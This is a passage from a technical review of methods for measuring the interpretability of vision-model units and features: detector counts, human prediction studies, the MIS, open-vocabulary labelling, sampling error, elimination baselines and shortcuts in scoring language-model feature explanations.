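Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on three tasks: classifying ImageNet images, dividing an image into labelled regions, and judging which parts of an image belong to the same object. They conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish this. Even a correlation of −0.77, between plausibility and performance at dividing images into labelled regions, was not significant. The correlations between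 interpretability and ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, similar to the rank correlation of −0.59 between accuracy and the MIS across 835 models. The results are also compatible with more capable models being harder to understand.

The localization of a feature's activations was a much better predictor. To measure it, the researchers applied the formula from their earlier study of dictionary features to the pixels of each heatmap. The formula gives 1 if all the activation is on one pixel and 0 if it is spread evenly over the image. A model's average score correlated at 0.91 with clicking, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

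A concentrated heatmap shows participants which part of each photograph to examine, whereas a diffuse one leaves them to guess what large regions have in common. The scoring method alone probably does not explain why participants score higher on concentrated features, since random clicks score lower on them. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored nearly nine points higher than DINOv2 on the clicking task. But the models also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot show that locality caused the higher score.

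Models also tended to score higher if they grouped images into broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as closer to a spider than to grass. Matching people's judgements of finer visual similarity made no clear difference.

### Naming versus the fixed list

The clicking scores correlated at 0.84 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement, so the six models ranked similarly on free naming and prediction. If describing features in words made detector counts disagree with human prediction, the description task should have produced a noticeably different ranking. The disagreement therefore more likely comes from the fixed list than from naming itself.

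The evidence for this is limited. Much of the correlation comes from the gap between supervised and foundation models. Among just the four foundation models, the medians in the table give correlations of about 0.75 between clicking and plausibility, 0.61 between clicking and agreement, and roughly zero between plausibility and agreement. Correlations from only four models are weak evidence, but these do not show that the tasks agree on finer differences between models.

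The experiment also did not count detectors, so nobody knows how Network Dissection would rank these models. The models are all transformers, while the conflict between the two measures mainly concerns convolutional networks such as GoogLeNet and ResNet. Participants saw sparse autoencoder features, each meant to respond to one thing. Naming and prediction might agree less for ordinary units, since someone can learn to predict a unit's response to cats and cars without finding a single phrase that covers both.

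Broden's concept list may exaggerate the disadvantage of self-supervised networks in detector counts, but it probably does not account for all of it. DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored lower than the supervised ViT-B on tasks that used no concept list.

A direct test would be to run Network Dissection on the same features, since they have a value at every patch and can be compared with labelled regions. If people could locate and describe many of the features that received no label, the list would be missing concepts that people recognise. The test would also show whether the share of such features differs between models, which could change how the models rank.

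### Labelling without a fixed list

Open-vocabulary labelling lets a program describe a unit with words that no annotator has attached to the images. MILAN was an early example. It starts from a set E of 15 images that strongly activate the unit, with the active regions marked, and looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

The first term is high if a person would be likely to describe those regions with d. The second favours specific descriptions over phrases that people use for many units. On four networks that MILAN had not been trained on, its descriptions scored 0.31 to 0.38 for similarity to human descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for labels from Network Dissection. Part of this advantage may come from style, since MILAN learned from descriptions of the same kind, while Network Dissection gives only a word or two.

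A description that resembles what people write can still be wrong about the unit. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test descriptions against the unit's activations instead:

1. An image generator draws pictures of the description.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. The program calculates how often a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does. This is an AUC, so 0.5 is chance.

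For output units, whose labels are known, the correct label scored 0.98 or 0.99 and random labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49. For hidden units in six networks, MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, close to chance. Two methods that choose from existing words scored much higher. CLIP-Dissect, which used 20,000 common English words as well as the dataset's labels, averaged between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT, which used only the dataset's labels, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96, but it has an advantage because it chooses labels to maximise AUC.

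MILAN scores low partly because its descriptions are often vague, such as "similar patterns". But Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that image generators struggle with abstract concepts. A correct description such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" could fail because the generator cannot draw it. The test therefore favours features that are easy to draw, much as a fixed list favours features that somebody has labelled.

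CoSy's score is also an inverse AUC, so it too can fail to penalise labels that are too narrow. For a unit that responds to all cats, "black cats" can score as well as "cats".

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) also uses image generation to search for labels. A language model is given a scoreboard of concepts and their scores, then proposes a new concept. An image generator produces five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept based on the best three, and the program returns the highest-scoring concept.

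The scoreboard starts with ImageNet class names. For one unit, these included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search settled on "weightlifting". On average, a new concept replaced the best starting label for 25% of units. This is a rough estimate of how often a list of 1,000 classes lacks the best available label for a unit in the late layers of these networks. The estimate may be too high, because a new phrase can score higher just by being narrower or by producing more striking pictures.

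Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge several problems. For a polysemantic unit, the search may follow only one of the things the unit responds to. It can also fail if the starting labels are unrelated to the feature, as happened with one that responds to graduation clothes. Specialised fields such as medical imaging may lack good enough language models and image generators. LINE's average correlation with activations over whole datasets was the highest of the four methods compared but only about 0.05, so better words for the strongest activations still leave most of a unit's behaviour unexplained.

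La Rosa and Gilpin keep the IoU but replace the human annotation with a segmentation model, which marks a user's list of concepts in the images. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows. The original dataset did not label these, so the program had described the unit with "trade name", at an IoU of 0.093. When the researchers added the missing concepts, the description included them and the IoU rose.

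In a study with 100 participants, people also found these explanations more relevant for the bird classifier, rating them 4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51 for explanations based on the human-labelled everyday scenes. However, somebody still has to think of the missing concept. Segmentation models also have difficulty with visual patterns that are not objects, so horizontal lines could remain a problem even after a user adds them to the list.

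Free-text labels aren't necessarily better than labels chosen from a predefined list. In the human evaluation by Oikarinen and colleagues, the best method, Linear Explanations, chose its labels from such a list. Labels from two methods that use large language models had an average correlation of about 0.12 with the activations, compared with 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect. They think the language-model labels are often too specific and vary more in quality from unit to unit, but that these methods might do better on sparse autoencoder features.

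Open vocabularies also make it harder to count detectors. With a fixed list, two units detect the same concept if they have the same label. With free text, one unit might be labelled "hen" and another "chicken", and the count depends on whether these are the same concept. La Rosa and Gilpin had this problem when they compared human and automatic annotations, where one might label a unit "CD player" and the other "video player". They used WordNet to merge related concepts, but it could not merge "cushion" and "pillow".

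## From unit scores to a model ranking: counting, averaging and chance levels

Two measures can agree about every unit and still rank models in opposite orders, because researchers combine the unit scores differently. Network Dissection counts the distinct concepts in a layer, while the human study and the MIS average over units. Adding units can raise the count but never lower it, whereas it lowers the average if the new units score below the current average.

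### An invented example

Suppose that models A and B each have a single layer. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 256 | 2,048 | B |
| Detector units | 100 | 500 | B |
| Distinct concepts | 60 | 150 | B |
| Share of units that are detectors | 39% | 24% | A |
| Mean human prediction accuracy | 88% | 80% | A |

Model B ranks higher on Network Dissection's measure, the number of distinct concepts, but Model A ranks higher on average accuracy and on the share of its units that are detectors.

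The two measures can rank the models in opposite orders even if they rank the individual units in the same order. Suppose the detectors in both models have an average accuracy of 95%. To produce the averages in the table, the remaining units must average about 84% in model A and 75% in model B. If model B's remaining units also have lower IoUs than model A's, a higher IoU can go with a higher accuracy across all 2,304 units.

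Randomly deleting 1,276 of model B's 1,548 non-detector units would raise its average to 88%, but its count would stay at 150. Adding fifty copies of a very predictable dog detector to model A would raise its average and its share of detectors without adding a concept.

One way to remove the effect of size is to draw 256 units at random from model B and count their concepts. Each unit then has a one-in-eight chance of selection. If concept c has m_c detectors, the expected number of concepts in the sample is approximately

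Σ [1 − (7/8)^m_c]

where the sum runs over all the concepts. The result is highest when the detectors cover the concepts as evenly as possible. Here that means three detectors for 100 of the concepts and four for the other 50, which gives about 54 concepts. Model A has 60, so model B's lead in this example comes entirely from its size.

A cruder correction is to divide the number of distinct concepts by the number of units, as Zhou and colleagues did when VGG came first. This gives 23% for model A and 7% for model B, a threefold difference, although samples of equal size would contain 60 concepts for A and at most 54 for B. The ratio understates large layers because the number of distinct concepts grows more slowly than the number of units once detectors start to duplicate one another.

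In Zhou, Bau and Torralba's counts for networks trained on Places, 32% of AlexNet's 256 units and 38% of ResNet's 2,048 units are object detectors, so ResNet has both more detectors and a higher share of them. A random sample of 256 ResNet units would contain at most about 60 object concepts, compared with AlexNet's 40. The number could be much lower if most of ResNet's detectors belong to a few common concepts. The published totals therefore do not show how much of ResNet's lead in distinct concepts would remain if equal numbers of units were compared.

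### Wider layers

Bau and colleagues tested the effect of layer width in AlexNet. They removed its fully connected layers, widened the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, and connected the average of each channel directly to the output. After training on Places365, this network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet, but it had many more detector units and distinct concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of concepts.

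The 768-unit network also had a different output stage from the 256-unit one, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of width. Zhou and colleagues later also tripled the width of every earlier convolutional layer except the first, and found more distinct concepts in those layers as well. This makes width a likely cause of the increase.

Bau and colleagues suggest that the count may have stopped rising because AlexNet cannot separate any more concepts, or because additional concepts do not help it classify scenes. They do not say whether the extra units in the widest layers duplicated existing detectors or matched no concept. Duplicates of a predictable detector would probably raise average accuracy, while units with no clear pattern would lower it.

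The MIS also tends to be higher in wider layers. In their 2024 study, Zimmermann and colleagues grouped layers by relative width, which makes layers from models of different sizes easier to compare. The correlation between relative width and average MIS was 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers, but only 0.41 for batch-normalization layers. Both correlations come from just five group averages, so they are weak evidence about individual layers.

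Superposition would explain a benefit from width, since a layer with more units can represent fewer features with each unit. But Zimmermann and colleagues warn that the apparent benefit may come from another property that correlates with width, such as depth. Convolutional networks usually have their widest layers near the end, and the MIS rises with depth through most of a network.

Width may help to explain which layers of a model score well, but it may not explain differences between models. The wide ResNet-50 from the human study appears to rank slightly below the ordinary ResNet-50 on the MIS.

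Width also affects how much each layer counts toward the average. Suppose a model has one layer of 64 units with an average score of 0.80 and another of 512 units with an average of 0.90. The model's average is 0.85 if the two layers are weighted equally and 0.89 if all 576 units are. The 2023 human study weighted layers roughly equally because it drew a layer before drawing a unit. The MIS ranking covers every unit in the layers it includes, so wide layers count for more in it than in the human study.

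### The least interpretable units

Most of the difference between models in average MIS comes from their worst units. For each of the 835 models, Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of its units' MIS. The 95th percentile was about 0.95 for nearly all models. The 5th percentile varied much more and was higher in the models with the highest averages.

They also plotted the full distribution of scores for 15 models. In models with a narrow or medium range, the distribution had one peak and a tail of lower scores. In models with a wide range, it usually had two peaks. The larger peak was at about the same score as the single peak in the other models, and the smaller one was just above 0.5, the score for guessing.

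Suppose 69% of a model's units score 0.91 and the other 31% score 0.55. The average is then 0.80, roughly the lowest of any model. A model could therefore have one of the lowest averages even though more than two thirds of its units were as predictable as those of the best models.

A detector count ignores how far a unit falls below the IoU threshold. Units with IoUs of 0.039 and zero both add nothing, so a layer's count is the same whether its unlabelled units are nearly detectors or respond to nothing recognisable. The count can also include some of the least predictable units, because a unit that responds to several unrelated things can still overlap one of them well enough to pass.

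For a researcher who only wants to find some understandable units in a model, a count or the score of the best units may be more relevant than an average. Someone who wants to explain everything a layer does has to account for the bad units too. Zimmermann and colleagues also compared the models by their worst units, and the models differed more on this measure than on the average.

The MIS average excludes constant units, since they have no behaviour to predict. Zimmermann and colleagues treat a unit as constant if its highest and lowest values over the whole ImageNet training set differ by less than 10⁻⁸. Such units make up more than 1% of the total in 89 of the models, and more than 5% in 22. Constant units do not affect a detector count, but they would lower the share of units that are detectors.

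### Whether the human ranking is reliable

The average scores in the human study come from 84 units per model, so some differences between models could be due to which units the researchers happened to sample. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the models in pairs and corrected for the number of tests. With natural references, most differences were not statistically significant.

The study was large enough to detect only fairly big differences. The researchers planned for a 95% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, which they considered practically relevant, at a significance level of 0.01, allowing for up to five tests. Comparing every pair among nine models takes 36 tests, which require a stricter correction and so reduce the chance of detecting any one difference.

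With the pilot's standard deviation of 15 points between units, the standard error of the difference between two models is

√(0.15²/84 + 0.15²/84) ≈ 0.023

which makes the 95% range about 4.5 points on either side. ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer ViT-B/32 scored 80%. A difference of three points is well within that range, and detecting it as reliably as a ten-point difference would take about eleven times as many units, or roughly 950 per model.

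A better design could reduce this number. In their 2026 pilot, Colin and colleagues checked whether it was better to test more units or to test each unit more often. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from the many responses they had for each of 80 DINOv2 units. The model's average varied by 0.014 between samples when they kept all the responses for only 30 units, and by 0.028 when they kept all 80 units but only three responses to one image for each.

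The same applies to the 2023 study. If the researchers had spread their 2,520 responses per model over 2,520 units instead of 84, the standard error of a model's average would have been about 0.8 points instead of 1.6, assuming that responses are independent. But they would then have had no useful scores for individual units.

The MIS has almost no sampling error of this kind because it covers nearly all of a model's units, so even tiny differences can be statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues found significant differences in MIS between layer types, but they describe these differences as small and attribute their significance to the large number of scores. The highest and lowest of the 835 models differ by only about 11 points. If ten points is also the right standard for the MIS, hardly any two models in the ranking differ by a practically relevant amount.

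However, that standard is a judgement, and it applies to a task that the researchers made as easy as possible. Models with nearly equal scores on this task could differ more on the harder versions, but the researchers tested only two of the nine models on those.

Detector counts vary between training runs of the same architecture. Bau and colleagues report repeated runs only for AlexNet, so it is hard to judge how large a difference between two architectures must be to exceed this variation.

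### Answering correctly by elimination

People can also answer a forced-choice trial by elimination, without finding any pattern in the strong references. Colin and colleagues tested how often this succeeds, using ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 from the 2023 study.

They kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, ranked around 25,000 out of 50,000. These images carry little or no information about what activates the unit strongly, so if the task measured only people's understanding of this, they should have been right half the time.

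| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Trials | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Accuracy with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 58.1% to 62.0% | 51.3% to 55.9% |
| Accuracy in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |

Both results are significantly above 50%. Accuracy without useful strong references differs by 6.4 points between the models, twice the gap between their original scores. Relative to these baselines, ResNet-50 gains 23 points and ViT-B/32 gains about 26, which reverses the order of the two models. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores are not comparable across architectures, which is why they used the clicking task instead.

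The reversal is uncertain because subtracting a baseline adds the baseline's sampling error to that of the original score. With the earlier estimate for the 2023 scores, the corrected difference of 3.4 points has a 95% range of about 5.4 points on either side, so neither the original order nor the reversed one is well established. The evidence that the two baselines differ is stronger, although the published intervals may be too narrow because many trials share a participant or a unit.

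Participants could also have found clues in the query images alone. Borowski and colleagues ruled this out for InceptionV1, where accuracy without references was close to 50%. The 2026 control did not test participants without references, so it does not directly show that the whole baseline comes from the weak references.

### Whether to subtract the baseline

Subtracting the baseline assumes that the strong references add the same number of correct answers whatever the baseline is. This is doubtful, because a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. A model with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one at 53.6% can gain up to 46.4.

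Another approach assumes that participants recognise the unit's pattern in a fraction k of trials and always answer those correctly. In the remaining trials they fall back on elimination and succeed with the baseline probability b. Their total accuracy s is then

s = k + (1 − k)b

so that k = (s − b)/(1 − b). This gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie.

Participants may instead combine both kinds of evidence in every trial. Suppose the strong and weak references provide independent, normally distributed evidence and people weigh it as well as possible. Let z(p) be the point below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies. The accuracy t that people would reach from the strong references alone then satisfies

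z(t)² = z(s)² − z(b)²

which gives about 82% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 83% | 80% | ResNet-50 |
| Subtract the baseline | 23 points | 26 points | ViT-B/32 |
| Recognition or elimination in each trial | 57.5% | 56.9% | Nearly equal |
| Independent evidence combined | 82% | 80% | ResNet-50 |

The experiment does not show which of these assumptions is closest to what people do. The reversal depends on choosing subtraction, so it is a weak basis for calling ViT-B/32 more interpretable.

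It is also debatable whether elimination is a mistake. Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) list two strategies for the task: recognising what the strong references share, and recognising what the weak ones share. Under the predictability definition, someone who knows what keeps a unit's activation low knows something about its behaviour. Participants also receive the weak references as part of the explanation.

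Barez and colleagues define an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy at predicting a model's behaviour with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. If the explanation includes both sets of references, the baseline should be people's accuracy with no references. If that accuracy is close to 50% for every model, as it was for InceptionV1, subtracting it does not change the ranking.

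Correcting for the baseline from the 2026 control measures only how much the strong references help someone who already has the weak ones. That comparison is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to say what a unit detects. The uncorrected score is more relevant for a researcher who only wants to predict which of two extreme images activates the unit more.

Only two of the nine models have a measured baseline, so nobody can correct the whole human ranking yet. The MIS probably has the same problem, since it also uses the weak references, but running the control on it would take much less work. A program could replace the strong references with images from the middle of each unit's range and compute a baseline for all 835 models.

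### Shortcuts in scoring language-model explanations

Automated scoring of language-model features has a similar problem. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines tests that score written explanations of sparse autoencoder features. In one of these, called fuzzing, a language model receives an explanation and a text with some tokens (words or word fragments) marked, then classifies whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

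Neuronpedia is a website that publishes features of language models and their explanations. Chen looked at its stored results for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The texts that activated a feature were usually 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. The middle token was therefore marked in nearly all of these texts, but in almost none of the texts that did not activate the feature.

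A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% without using the explanation. The language models that received the explanation reached 83.8%. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in the non-activating texts were in random positions instead, the rule's accuracy would be 88.0%, which is not clearly better than the language models'. A second rule, which used only the number of marked tokens, reached 96.9% regardless of where the marks were.

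Chen also derives a limit for rules of this kind. If a rule uses only one property of a text's construction, such as the number of marks, its balanced accuracy is at most

½(1 + TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between that property's distributions in activating and non-activating texts. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Marking both groups of texts according to the same distribution would therefore reduce every such rule to 50%, although Chen has not yet built a test of this kind.

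The language models used as scorers may not have relied on the shortcuts in the data. In the few cases where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely chose that answer. But they tended to be more accurate on features where counting the marks worked well, so Chen leaves open whether they used the count.

Chen then tested whether the position shortcut changes the order of features. One commercial model predicted the activations, and this time the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. The average score was 0.478 on the stored texts and 0.331 on passages cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The score fell for 44 of 49 features, but the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, and the test did not show that the shortcut reorders features. The passages also differed from the stored texts in length and in the proportion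 of activating texts, so the shortcut may not account for the entire drop.

Chen's rules are only partly comparable to the image task. They ignore the explanation completely, whereas people who answer by elimination still use half of the reference images. Chen also compared features within one autoencoder, while the image control gave different baselines for two models. A shortcut can change a ranking only if it raises some models' scores more than others.

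Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best result a rule can achieve on the same examples without the explanation. The equivalent for the image task would be reporting 83% beside 60.0% for ResNet-50, and 80% beside 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Readers could then see how much of each score people can reach without useful strong references, and researchers would not have to choose a formula for subtracting it.
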